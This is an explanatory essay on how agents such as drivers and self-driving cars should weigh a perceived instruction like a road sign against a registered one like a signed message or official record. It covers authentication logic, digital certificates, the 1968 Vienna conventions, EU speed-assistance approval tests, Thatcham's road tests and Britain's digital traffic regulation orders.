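# Perceived versus Registered Authority: What Agents Should Do When a Sign and a Signed Record Disagree

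## How an instruction gets its authority

On a country road, a car's camera detects a round sign marked 50, but the map stored in the car gives the speed limit there as 80. The car or its driver has a few seconds to decide which to follow.

Any agent that takes instructions from more than one source can receive instructions that conflict. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions based on instructions, such as a driver, a pilot, a self-driving car, a robot or an AI program. A perceived instruction is one the agent gets by seeing, hearing or reading its surroundings, such as a road sign, a police officer's raised hand or a line of text on a web page. A registered instruction is in an official record or a message whose issuer (the person or body that gives the instruction) the agent can check. Neither kind should always take precedence, because a new sign may be more current than an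 old record, but the record may be right if someone has turned the sign round. Lawmakers and engineers therefore write precedence rules, which set in advance which source the agent should follow when two conflict. A good rule depends on what makes an instruction binding.

### Four questions

People may call an instruction authoritative in any of four senses, and the sign marked 50 could lack authority in any one of them but still have it in the others.

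- Did it come from the stated issuer? A prankster may have put the sign up. An instruction is authenticated if the agent can show that it came from the stated issuer and that nobody has altered it.
- Was the issuer entitled to give it? A building contractor may have put up a perfectly real sign on a road where only the county can lower the limit. An instruction is authorised if its issuer was entitled to give that instruction, in that place, at that time.
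- Is it correct and current? The road crew may have finished in March and left the sign behind.
- Does it apply to this agent, here and now? The 50 may bind only lorries, or only traffic on the slip road.

The 80 on the map is open to the same doubts, because a mapping company copied it from some source, on some date, for some class of vehicle.

Computer scientists pulled part of this apart decades ago. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), gave the usual split: authentication answers the question "Who said this?", while authorisation settles who is trusted to do what. Two years earlier Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, had written formal rules for how far a recipient may go in believing a message. Stripped of notation, with Q for the issuer and X for the statement, the reasoning runs:

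1. The message checks out under Q's key, so Q once said X.
2. X is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the present exchange, so Q still holds to X.
3. Q has jurisdiction over X, so the recipient may believe X.

Each step needs its own premise. Without freshness, a recipient knows only that Q said X at some time, perhaps years ago. The last step needs the most care, because in this logic a statement counts as true if the speaker has jurisdiction over it. That works fairly well for rules, since a speed limit is more or less whatever the competent body has set, but badly for reports of fact. A bridge may be shut even though the highways department has announced that it is open, and a body with full powers can still mistype a number.

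The logic has no separate rule for whether a message applies to the agent that receives it. Abadi and Needham (1996) came closer to one in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*. They argued that understanding a message is not enough to act on it, and that designers should state the conditions for acting clearly enough for a reviewer to judge them. They also advised naming the parties inside the message wherever its meaning depends on who they are. One of their examples is a published scheme in which the sender signed a message without naming the person it was for, so the recipient could pass it on, with the signature still valid, and pose as the sender to somebody else.

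### Signatures, certificates and revocation

Suppose a county roads office wants to send passing cars the message "Mill Lane, 50 km/h, until Friday 18:00." How would a car verify that the message is genuine?

The office first generates two matching numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for digital signatures, describes the remaining steps. The office's computer reduces the message to a short number called a digest, using a published method that makes it infeasible to find two messages with the same digest. The computer then combines the digest with the private key to produce the digital signature. The car receives the message and signature together, computes the digest itself, and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the digest.

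RSA, one of the approved methods, shows the idea with toy numbers. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, the private key the pair 33 and 7, and the digest of the Mill Lane message 4. The office raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. That is the signature. The car raises 16 to the power 3, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 4, the same as the digest it has just computed. Had somebody changed 50 to 80 on the way, the car's digest would be some other number and the two would not match. In real use the number in the place of 33 has more than 600 digits, and an ordinary computer has no practical way to work back from the public key to the private one. (NIST does not expect these methods to hold against a large quantum computer.)

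So far the car has verified only that the holder of a certain private key signed the message. This doesn't identify the holder. As NIST points out, anyone with a working pair of keys can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The car therefore also needs a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a body called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named holder. Before signing, the authority should check that the applicant really is the roads office and holds the matching private key. The carmaker has already stored the authority's own public key in the car. The car uses that key to check the certificate, then uses the office's public key from the certificate to check the message.

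The mathematics does not ensure that the authority checks carefully before issuing a certificate. Cryptosmith (2019), a website on computer security, recounts how someone posing as a Microsoft representative exploited this weakness in early 2001. A certificate obtained that way puts the company's name on the impostor's key, and every later calculation is still correct.

Proving who issued an instruction doesn't prove that they had the authority to issue it. The roads office may be who it claims to be and still have no power over Mill Lane, which could belong to the national highways agency. Certificates can carry limits for this reason, such as "speed limits, county roads only". The IETF, the internet's main standards body, separates identity and authorisation into different certificates. Its standard *An Internet Attribute Certificate Profile for Authorization* compares the first to a passport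 and the second to an entry visa, which a different authority typically issues and which expires sooner. Limits like these help show whether an office was entitled to give an instruction, provided that whoever wrote them knew the law and that the car reads them. A car that checks the signature but not the limits will accept instructions that a genuine office had no power to give.

The office's private key can also be stolen. Suppose a thief copies it on Tuesday and the certificate is valid until December. The certificate authority can revoke the certificate, or withdraw it before it expires, but this has no effect on a car that doesn't receive the notice. Lampson and colleagues describe two remedies. The authority can keep track of everyone who holds a copy of the certificate and notify them all, which fails for any holder out of contact. Or it can give each copy a short life and require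 holders to fetch a new one, which works only if the source is reachable when the old copy expires.

It is hard to build a source that is both very secure and always reachable, so one proposal uses two sources and requires them to agree. One is secure and issues long-lived statements, and the other is highly available and issues short-lived ones. An attacker who takes over the available source can at worst delay a revocation. The design requires regular contact, however, so a car in a valley without coverage must either accept a certificate it can't refresh or disregard a message that may be valid.

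A message can pass every check and still be wrong. Even if the key is safe, the certificate is in date and the office has full power over Mill Lane, the clerk may have typed 50 instead of 30, or the works may have finished on Wednesday without anyone withdrawing the message. The signature would still be valid, because checking it uses only the characters of the message, and no calculation on those characters can reveal the state of the road. The expiry time helps a little, though the same clerk chose it. The signature also can't show whether the car is on Mill Lane or on the service road ten metres away. The car relies on its own estimate of its position for that, which the roads office never signed.

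### How a metal sign earns trust

Hundreds of millions of drivers obey road signs that carry no signature, and they are usually right to. Several ordinary facts give them reason to trust a sign, much as keys and certificates give a recipient reason to trust a message.

Standard form is one cue that a sign has authority. The preamble to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968) calls international uniformity of signs, signals and markings necessary to make traffic easier and roads safer. Uniformity also helps drivers judge authority, because a driver who has seen thousands of speed limit signs will notice one in the wrong typeface. Drivers also judge a sign by its location. They expect a speed limit at the edge of a village and a warning before a bend, and they are suspicious of a motorway sign in a car park.

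The law also protects the form of road signs. A companion treaty of the same date, the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), requires states that have not joined the signs treaty to keep their signs a coherent system. These states must also prohibit boards or devices that road users might confuse with real signs, and prohibit attaching unrelated things to a sign or its post. The treaty sets no penalties for breaking these bans, leaving them to national law.

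Tampering with a sign also takes effort. The culprit has to go there and risks being seen, and misleads only the traffic on one stretch of road. A thief with a stolen signing key can issue false limits for every road the certificate covers without leaving home. Hundreds of people pass a sign, including residents who know what the limit was last week, and any of them can ring the council, whereas a false message sent to a single car has no such witnesses.

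None of this proves that a sign has authority. A good forgery in a likely spot will fool most drivers for a while, and a genuine sign that a crew forgot to take down will fool nearly all of them. But a physical sign has an advantage over a record because it stands where it applies and faces the people it addresses, so drivers can largely tell from its position whether it is meant for them. A registered instruction has to specify the road, direction, hours and class of vehicle, and the agent has to match each of these to its own situation.

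### The order of precedence in the 1968 Convention

The Convention on Road Traffic, concluded in Vienna in 1968 and in force since 1977, ranks the instructions that road users receive. Under Article 5, they must comply with signs, lights and markings "even if the said instructions appear to contradict other traffic regulations". The same article puts traffic lights above signs regulating priority, so a green light overrides a give-way sign at the same junction. Under Article 6, road users must promptly obey authorised officials directing traffic, even when their instructions conflict with signs, lights, markings or regulations. The United Nations lists 91 parties to the treaty, and the United States is not among them.

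The two articles give no reasons for this order, but a plausible one is that each step up the ranking brings the decision closer to the place and time where it applies. Legislators write general rules for every road, an engineer chooses a sign for one spot, a light changes from minute to minute, and an officer can see the overturned lorry. An instruction given closer to that place and time is more likely to be current and meant for the people in front of it.

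That closeness matters only if the officer is genuine. The treaty relies on visual recognition. It requires officials directing traffic to be "easily identifiable at a distance, at night as well as by day", and recommends a small set of standard gestures, such as an arm raised upright for "attention, stop". Articles 5 and 6 rank instructions on the assumption that the driver has already recognised them correctly, and contain no test for telling a real officer or sign from a false one.

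Every instruction that the treaty ranks above the general rules is a perceived one, meaning that a driver can see it from the road. The general rules, which a driver can't see, come last. The ranking doesn't include maps, databases or signed radio messages, which its drafters had little reason to consider in 1968. Article 5 settles the case of the 50 and the 80 in favour of the sign if the camera has read a genuine sign that applies to the car, but those conditions are in doubt.

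### Wrongly obeying and wrongly ignoring

An agent that gets those points wrong can wrongly obey an instruction that has no authority or wrongly ignore one that does. Reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose a car meets 1,000 signs, of which 980 are valid and 20 are fakes or leftovers. If it obeys every sign, it wrongly obeys 20 and wrongly ignores none. Now suppose it obeys only signs that also appear in an official record, which contains 2 of the 20 bad signs but lacks 50 of the valid ones because it is some weeks out of date. The car then wrongly obeys 2 signs and wrongly ignores 50, which may or may not be an improvement, depending on what the signs were.

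Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that an instruction has authority, *O* the harm from wrongly obeying it and *I* the harm from wrongly ignoring it. Obeying has the lower expected harm when *p* × *I* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *O*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *O* / (*O* + *I*). For an order to stop, wrongly ignoring it might do nine times as much harm as wrongly obeying it, so the threshold is 1 in 10 and the car should stop on fairly weak evidence. For an order to unlock the doors, the ratio might be reversed, and the threshold is then 9 in 10. A single standard of proof will therefore be wrong for many instructions.

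Computer security's usual way of handling failures doesn't work well on roads. Lampson and colleagues wanted their system to be "fail-secure", meaning that if an untrusted part breaks, the system may wrongly refuse access but will never wrongly grant it. That is sensible for a file server, since a wrongly refused user is annoyed and tries again. But when a car can't verify a red light, ignoring a genuine one is more dangerous than obeying a fake one.

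The formula doesn't account for people learning how the agent behaves. A car that stops on weak evidence is unlikely to miss a real stop sign, but anyone with a plausible-looking board can halt it. Once people learn this, a larger share of the stop signs it meets will be false, so *p* depends partly on how readily the agent obeys.

Only better evidence can reduce both errors together. A second source can supply it, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first source's. A map compiled from camera readings will tend to repeat the cameras' errors, so its agreement with the car's camera adds very little evidence.

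## Speed limits in European cars: camera against map

New cars in the European Union carry both of the sources that disagreed over whether the limit was 50 or 80. Since July 2024, EU law has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in every new car, van, lorry and bus. An ISA system works out the speed limit and shows it to the driver, then either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the vehicle's speed down. It typically combines a forward-facing camera that reads signs with a digital map that stores a limit for each stretch of road. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules, including one on which of the two sources takes precedence.

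### A rule in the recitals, a test in the annex

Under recital 4, carmakers may use cameras, maps and machine learning, but a real sign with a number on it "should always take precedence over any other in-vehicle available information". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the law, but recitals impose no duties by themselves. To get a car approved for sale, a manufacturer must meet the requirements in Annex I, which does not state that signs take precedence over maps.

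One of the approval tests has much the same effect, however. The European Commission requires testers to put up at least three different numerical signs of their choice along a road or test track. The car's map must not contain the signs' positions when the test begins, and on a public road the signs must differ from the usual ones. The car passes if it shows the number on every sign no later than 2 seconds after driving past. If the map gives 80 and the testers have put up a 50, a car that shows 80 will fail. The stated aim is for cars to recognise temporary signs at roadworks.

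A car that passes the test will accept a sign within 2 seconds, even if the sign went up that morning and isn't on any map. It would probably accept a prankster's sign too, if the design were right. Annex II lists each member state's speed limit signs, so the system can check what a sign looks like, but Annex I doesn't require it to check who put the sign up.

The two-second requirement applies only to signs in good order. They must follow national standards for design, size and position, and they can't be badly faded, bent or vandalised. Nothing may cover any part of them, such as snow, leaves or a road crew's bag. The car must also have had a clear view of the sign for at least 1 second, without fog, heavy rain or blinding sun.

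A separate test measures reliability in ordinary driving over 400 km of public roads, partly in the dark. The system passes if it has the correct limit for at least 90% of the whole drive and at least 80% of the part on each road type: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and similar. Testers leave out stretches where the sign was hidden, crooked, missing or ambiguous. They may also leave out an error caused by a very lifelike sign that didn't apply. The manufacturer can ask them to count a difficult stretch if the system got it right, so such stretches can raise the score but not lower it. A car could therefore pass with 90% but score lower on the same route if all the bad signs were counted.

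The regulation's term "perceived speed limit" is easy to misread. It means whatever limit the system determines from the camera, the map or both, so a limit taken entirely from a map counts as "perceived" even if there was no sign. The term is much broader than "perceived instruction", which covers only instructions an agent gets from its surroundings.

When the system can't determine a limit because the signs are hidden, missing or ambiguous, it must tell the driver with a dedicated signal. It may also show an assumed limit, but only with a prominent question mark beside it. This is a sensible way to display doubt, but it covers few of the cases that matter here. If the camera misreads a sign with high confidence, the wrong limit appears without a question mark, and Annex I doesn't require one when the camera and the map merely disagree.

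The manufacturer must keep the system this reliable for at least 14 years after it builds the car. If the system relies on a map, the manufacturer must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first 7 years and for a reasonable fee after that. The owner of a ten-year-old car may not pay for them.

### Why each source fails

A camera can't read a sign hidden by a parked lorry or an overgrown hedge. It can also read a sign that doesn't apply to the car. A limit for the slip road may be visible from the main carriageway, and a limit for lorries looks like a general limit unless the camera also reads the small plate underneath. The regulation's definitions don't resolve this problem for lanes, because a sign counts as applicable if it applies to at least one lane of the carriageway, even if the car is in another.

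The lights in electronic signs flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera may catch them half-lit. A note in Annex II therefore requires these signs to refresh at least 1,000 times a second, but carmakers cannot make a road authority comply.

Maps go wrong mainly by becoming outdated. If a map is updated yearly, a limit that changes the week after an update may stay wrong in the car for most of a year, and roadworks can start and finish without ever appearing on the map. Even when the map is correct, the car can look up the wrong limit if its estimate of its own position is off.

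Many limits have no numbered sign. A sign with a town's name may bring in the urban limit, and a sign with a struck-through number restores the national one, so the system needs information about local law. In Belgium, where the law differs by region, the expected reading under the regulation for a passenger car is 90 km/h after the sign that ends a built-up area. The regulation also permits a reading of 70 in regions where that is the formal limit, if the system can identify the region. Testers count a reading as correct if it matches either the catalogue or the actual limit, so a car can display 90 where the law allows 70 and still get full marks for that stretch.

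HERE says 60% of speed limits have no explicit sign and concludes that a camera alone can't reach the 90% mark, but it sells speed limit maps and so has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Recital 12 suggests that a fairly crude map, with only the coordinates of urban areas and main motorways, might fill much of the gap. Even so, the regulation describes the combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the most reliable option. The reasons above support this, since cameras are least reliable where no sign shows a number, and a map may not yet include a new sign.

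Annex I requires manufacturers to assess whether their map data is acceptable across the Union but gives no method for doing so. Van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard (2025) warn in *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* that different assessors may reach different results for the same map. They wrote the guideline for TISA, a traffic information industry association, which released a free version in January 2026. TISA (2026) names the mapmaker TomTom, the Danish Road Directorate and BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, as the framework's developers and describes it as non-binding guidance.

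The guideline uses precision and recall, two standard measures that correspond to the two errors an agent can make. Precision is the share of limits in the map that are correct, and when it is low, a car obeys limits that don't exist. Recall is the share of real limits that the map contains, and when it is low, a car ignores limits that are in force. Van der Laan and colleagues also list matters that the regulation doesn't define well enough, including assumed limits and roadworks limits that a car receives by radio.

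A carmaker's map is at best a copy of a registered instruction. Another EU regulation, in force since January 2025, should help official speed limits reach the map more directly. It requires holders of official speed limit data to make it available through national access points. Service providers must use the data once it reaches a minimum quality, and TISA has been developing a five-star scale to help define that minimum.

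### Accuracy by distance and by event

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation that rates cars for insurers, measured how well cameras and maps work together on real roads. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reported the findings in June 2026. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* identifies the cars and says the team drove just over 4,500 miles in more than three weeks. The team measured the share of the distance for which the correct limit was displayed, and recorded whether each car showed the correct limit whenever the limit changed.

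| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The gap arises because the score by distance depends on how far the car drives with each error on display, while the score by changes counts every error equally. Suppose the limit changes 40 times over 100 km, and a car gets 10 changes wrong and shows each wrong number for 0.9 km. The display is wrong for 9 km, so the car scores 91% by distance but 75% by changes. Slow responses don't explain the gap, since Thatcham disregarded delays of up to 2 seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

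More generally, if a route has *n* limit changes per kilometre, the car gets a share *e* of them wrong and each error lasts *L* kilometres on average, the score by distance is 1 − *n* × *e* × *L*, here 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.91. If the errors last only 0.2 km, the score by distance rises to 98% while the score by event stays at 75%. Long motorway stretches also inflate the score by distance, because *n* is small and the car can show one correct limit for many kilometres.

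The formula can also be inverted to estimate roughly how far the cars drove with the wrong limit. If each missed change led to one stretch with the wrong limit, those stretches averaged about a third of the distance between changes for the MG and about a sixth for the BMW.

The better measure depends on the use. Distance reflects how much of a journey a driver spends with wrong information, and the headline in Auto Express misreported the MG's result as failure "25% of the time". But a driver most needs the display just after the limit has changed, and may already know the limit ten kilometres later. Counting events reflects that need, but it treats a 50-metre error and a 5-kilometre error alike.

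Neither measure shows how large the errors were. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW, which was wrong least often, was off by much more. All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, though some of the low ones may have come from real signs in private car parks.

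Three cars are a small sample, although Autocar reports Thatcham's estimate that their systems represent 10% of those in new cars. The location matters more, because the EU rules require ISA to perform on roads in the Union, and a poor result in Britain doesn't show that a car would do equally badly in France. Britain also didn't require the system when the EU did, contrary to what Awan and Autocar state. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, said in its 2024 comment *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* that cars sold in the UK didn't have to have the system, but that it expected most manufacturers to leave it in.

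Thatcham wants regulators to add scoring by event, and Al-Ani suggests a pass mark of 90%, which only the BMW would have reached. Euro NCAP, the independent body that gives new cars their star ratings, has already included scoring by event. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2025) set out both measures for ratings from January 2026, and the July 2026 version added a definition of an event. Testers drive at least 2,000 km across three to five countries, and at least 60% of the distance in each country is on highways. In *Euro NCAP* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, calls this the first independent check of speed limit accuracy outside a test track, although Autocar describes an earlier 60-mile drive on mixed roads.

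The new definition of an event is better than a plain count of limit changes. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) counts a change in the displayed limit as an event even if the real limit has stayed the same, so a car loses marks for reacting to a sign it should have ignored. It gains marks for ignoring certain signs, such as one for another class of vehicle. The display must change within 2 seconds before or after the real limit does. The required score by distance is above 80%. The required score by events is given as "> 80 -10%", and the protocol doesn't explain the second figure.

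EU law has not followed. The European Commission amended the ISA regulation in 2023 without altering the tests in Annex I, and its *Berichtigung der Delegierten Verordnung (EU) 2021/1958 der Kommission* (2025) only corrected the German wording. In 2027 the Commission is to evaluate the General Safety Regulation, the parent law that makes ISA compulsory, and ETSC (2026) wants a swift revision to follow. ETSC also opposes a Commission proposal of December 2025 to freeze safety requirements for small electric cars for ten years, which could keep any stricter ISA test from applying to them.

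### Should the sign win?

For an ordinary driver, the case for putting signs first is strong. Temporary limits at roadworks protect people working in the road, and a map updated once a year will miss most of these limits. The law also notifies drivers of a limit through signs, whatever the legal status of the order behind them. A display that showed 80 beside a clear sign marked 50 would look faulty and encourage the driver to break the law.

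Recital 4 gives precedence to the "actual presence" of a sign, but the car has only a camera's reading. In practice, the camera overrides the map, even when it misreads a sign as 80 and the map's limit of 50 is correct, or when it accurately reads a sign that someone has altered. Recital 6 acknowledges that vandals may damage or manipulate signs, and provides that ISA makes its best effort while the driver always remains responsible.

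Al-Ani proposes handling misreadings by filtering out any number that isn't a recognised limit in the country concerned. Carmakers should do this, since Britain, for example, has no 100 mph limit. But British limits mostly run from 20 to 70 mph in steps of 10, so an error of 10 mph, the Tesla's usual error, will generally produce another recognised limit and pass the filter.

A stricter filter could reject readings that differ greatly from the map, but a new roadworks limit may also differ greatly, and a car that rejected it would fail the approval test with the unlisted signs. The system needs more evidence about the sign, such as a second sign on the other side of the road, the speed of surrounding traffic, or a signed message from roadside equipment. It could also require more evidence to raise the limit than to lower it, because showing 80 in a 50 zone is usually more dangerous than showing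 50 in an 80 zone. The two-second requirement leaves little time for this, because it applies to increases as well as decreases.

Leaving responsibility with the driver works when the driver has also seen the sign and can dismiss an obviously wrong limit. It works less well for a driver who missed the sign, who is also the person ISA could help most. Repeated errors weaken it further. Thatcham argues that they lead people to switch the system off, which is plausible, but its road tests measured accuracy, not drivers' habits. The regulation does require carmakers to report how much of the time or distance drivers travel with ISA off, and how often they override it.

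### When the limit controls the car

If ISA only gives a warning, a false reading does little harm, because the sound may last no more than 5 seconds and the driver can ignore it. In the earlier formula, *O*, the harm from wrongly obeying, is low, so the system can reasonably act on weak evidence. Sign-first therefore makes most sense when ISA only warns.

The regulation also allows a system that limits the car's speed. It must begin to act within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the displayed limit. It does so mainly by cutting engine power, and in cars and vans it may also use the brakes. The deceleration can't exceed 3 metres per second squared, but at that rate a car slows from 110 to 50 km/h in under 6 seconds, which a driver close behind may not expect. The driver must be able to override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, without having to push it to the floor.

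With a speed limiter, a limit that is too high merely fails to restrain the driver. If the displayed limit sets the cruise control, the same error can make the car accelerate when the driver's foot may not be near either pedal. Awan reports Thatcham's warning that implausible readings can cause harsh braking or acceleration in this way. *O* is therefore much higher with cruise control, and the car should need a higher probability that the reading is right before acting on it, although Recital 4 does not distinguish between the two systems.

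UN rules for cars that also steer themselves under supervision go a little further. As van der Laan and colleagues summarise them, the system must aim to find the limit for the car's current lane, keep it displayed, and never assist at speeds above the country's highest limit. In Britain, that ceiling would stop a car from acting on a reading of 100 mph, but not on a reading of 70 mph in a village.

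The driver is still legally responsible in such a car, but may be a poor safeguard. ETSC points to decades of research showing that automation encourages complacency and slows reactions. Asking the driver to confirm each new limit before the car adopts it would keep a human check on the camera. Euro NCAP leaves this choice to the manufacturer and awards cruise control that adopts the limit the same 8 points whether or not it asks for confirmation. Accuracy, measured by distance and by event, earns 4 points in total.

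## Britain's digital traffic orders: the record behind the sign

A car gets a speed limit second-hand, whether from its camera or its map. In Britain, a local limit usually comes from a traffic regulation order (TRO), a legal document that a council or other traffic authority makes to restrict the use of a particular stretch of road. The Department for Transport has set up a national digital database of these orders, partly for self-driving vehicles. A vehicle could use it to check a sign against a record from the authority that imposed the limit.

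A digital traffic order (D-TRO) would be a better record than a carmaker's map, but it is only a copy of the order that sets the rule. Even that original order may be unenforceable if the signs are missing.

### How a local rule comes to exist

A British council must make a legal order before the police can enforce a local speed limit, and a sign alone is not enough, as West Northamptonshire Council's *Traffic Regulation Orders Consultation* explains. The council first publishes a proposal. Anyone may object, and the council must normally consider the objections before it decides, according to Cycling UK's *More information about Traffic Regulation Orders*. For an experimental order, it can wait to consider them until it decides whether to make the order permanent.

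According to Swindon Borough Council's *Traffic Regulation Orders*, the last stage comes once workers have made the changes on the street. The council advertises the date the order takes effect, starts enforcing it on that date, and lets people view the sealed order for six weeks. Portsmouth City Council notes that a permanent order stays in force until the council updates or cancels it.

On most English streets with regular street lighting, the 30 mph speed limit comes directly from national law rather than a local order. A database of orders would therefore lack many of the limits drivers meet every day, even if every council kept its records perfectly.

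### When the order or the sign is missing

If a 30 mph sign on a country road has fallen into a ditch, the limit is still law. But where there is no street lighting, section 85 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 prevents a court from convicting a driver of exceeding a limit that no traffic signs indicate. In *Coombes v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2006), the High Court asked whether the signs along the driver's route had given adequate guidance by the point of the alleged offence. A sign that is standing but hidden may fail that test too.

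The opposite case is a 30 mph sign on a country road with no order behind it. Speeding means exceeding a limit imposed by legislation or by an order made under it. Neither imposes a 30 mph limit here, so the national limit of 60 applies and a driver doing 45 isn't speeding. But the driver can't tell from the road that the order is missing, so ignoring the sign would be unwise.

Some signs only announce a rule that comes from a traffic order, but with a stop sign, the offence under section 36 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 is disobeying the sign itself. The sign must have been lawfully placed, which the court presumes unless there is proof to the contrary.

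A traffic order with a legal flaw can go on binding drivers for years, because the 1984 Act largely prevents people from questioning an order in court once the time for a challenge has passed. When Kent County Council (2026) made a traffic scheme permanent in August 2026, it gave anyone until 21 September to challenge the order in the High Court, on the grounds that it went beyond the powers in the Act or that the council had broken a procedural requirement. A vehicle can only check that an order exists, but that is enough for most purposes.

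### Germany and Sweden

German courts treat a sign that imposes a ban or a duty as a general administrative order, which the traffic authority announces to drivers by putting the sign up. The authority's files also contain an instruction to install the sign, but it is addressed to the road crew. The Federal Administrative Court has held that a sign binds drivers if an average driver taking ordinary care could grasp it at a quick glance, whether or not a particular driver noticed it.

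An unlawful German sign generally remains binding until the authority or a court removes it, unless the defect is so serious that the sign is void. A prankster's sign has no effect, because no authority issued it. If a genuine sign disappears, the limit generally no longer binds passing drivers. A database of German signs could help a car check whether it has read a sign correctly, but it couldn't keep a limit in force after the sign had gone.

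Under a 2007 ordinance, Swedish authorities publish local traffic rules in a national collection on a website run by the Swedish Transport Agency. Signs still mark most of these rules on the road, but the published text is the official one, and anyone can look it up.

The legal source of an ordinary local speed limit therefore differs by country. It is the sign in Germany, the published text in Sweden, and the sealed order in Britain, where a missing sign can still prevent a conviction. No single rule giving precedence to a car's camera or its database would reflect the law in all three countries. The EU's preference for numbered signs over other information in the car fits German law best.

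### A power, and so far no duty

Unlike Sweden's system, Britain's digital database doesn't move the rule online. The government's explanatory notes to the Automated Vehicles Act, in *Policy background*, give a practical reason for the database. Traffic authorities have traditionally kept their orders on paper or in separate systems, in formats that vary between authorities, so companies developing self-driving vehicles may struggle to obtain them.

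Section 93 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State make regulations requiring authorities in England to provide information about their traffic orders. The Welsh Ministers have the same power for Wales. The power covers permanent, experimental and temporary orders, as well as orders for special events and speed limits. An authority may also have to provide information about another body's order that applies in the authority's area.

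The regulations must specify who receives the information, when, and in what form. They can require a format "as it exists from time to time", so the Department can revise the format without asking Parliament for new regulations. They can also cover orders made before the Act. Whoever makes regulations under this power must believe that they will help information about traffic rules reach self-driving vehicles or other electronic driving equipment.

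None of this binds councils until the regulations are in force. AppyWay, which sells software for making these orders, wrongly says in *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* that the Act already requires digital data.

The regulations have been slow to arrive. The Department began testing the database privately in November 2024, when authorities could use it voluntarily. A consultation on the draft regulations ran from 23 January to 21 March 2025. It asked what authorities must send and when, according to *Consultation on draft regulations for digital traffic orders* (2025) by HAUC(UK), which brings together highway authorities and utility companies. The database had received its 10,000th order by the time Sally Kendall wrote in *DfT priorities* that she expected the final regulations later in 2025. Huseyin (2025) reported the database's public launch on 10 October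 in *Digital TRO project enters ‘beta phase’*.

A year later, the regulations had still not gone before Parliament. On 29 September 2026, AppyWay wrote that they should do so soon and that councils would then have about 12 weeks to start producing new orders in the digital format. On that timetable, the duty could not begin before late December 2026.

### Who pays, and for which orders

The government has cited support of over 87% for compulsory digital orders. The figure comes from a 2022 consultation, reported in the Department for Transport's *Traffic regulation orders*. Of the 302 people and organisations that answered the question, 265 agreed, but 189 of those were private individuals. Support was lower among the traffic authorities, which would have to do the work, with 31 of 45 (69%) agreeing and 13 disagreeing.

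Authorities that work on paper, or mainly in Word and Excel, have the most to do, because the requirement would force them to replace their systems. One authority wanted to leave out temporary orders. This would have spared it much routine work, but it would also have left the record without the roadworks limits that a stored map is most likely to miss.

AppyWay reports that on 24 September 2026 the Department confirmed a one-year payment of £37,000 to each highway authority in England, regardless of size, for a total of about £5.9 million. That may cover little of the work in a county with decades of paper orders, although AppyWay says councils that start early typically transfer all their data in two to three months.

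Old orders are a problem for the data as well as the budget. The Department acknowledges in *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* that the content of existing orders is "in some cases somewhat incompatible" with its standard format. AppyWay expects the duty to cover only new orders at first, which would ease the burden on councils but leave the database without older orders that they haven't digitised.

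Technology companies have mostly complained about the delay. In an open letter quoted in UKTN's *Transport tech firms demand clarity DTRO deadline* (2025), they warned that uncertainty was "paralysing local authority action". Dan Hubert, AppyWay's chief executive, said that the expected date had slipped from July 2025 to October and then towards 2026, costing the country "millions a day in lost productivity". The date did slip, but the cost is much harder to believe, because the Department for Transport's *Reform of traffic regulation orders impact assessment* (February 2022) put the net saving to business from its whole package of reforms at £2.7 million a year.

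The same assessment estimated a total benefit of £15.4 million and a benefit to business of £23.3 million, which implies a net cost of about £8 million to everyone else, presumably mostly the authorities. Both complaints can therefore be fair, because councils would bear costs for a system that mainly benefits others, and a firm deadline would still help them decide when to buy software and train staff.

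### What a D-TRO record contains

Anyone can use the database for free after registering. The Department for Transport's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) says a D-TRO is a digital extract of a legal order and "not a legal document" itself. The Department doesn't intend councils to create orders in the database or publish them there first, so each record is a copy of a decision made elsewhere.

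Each record corresponds to one order, and the Department for Transport's *A Tour of the Data Model* describes its main parts. Codes identify the authority that created the order, the one now responsible for it, and every authority whose roads it affects. The record divides the order into provisions, each with one kind of rule, the places and times it applies, and any exemptions. An order that lowers a speed limit and adds a bus lane on the same street needs at least two provisions. Once an authority has made an order, the record must give the date it takes effect.

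The authority can change a record after publishing it, with a label showing whether the new version is an amendment, the correction of an error, an update to the planned dates, or a full revocation. A car that downloaded last month's version would not have any later changes, so it needs to check for newer versions, much as it would need to check whether a certificate authority had revoked a certificate.

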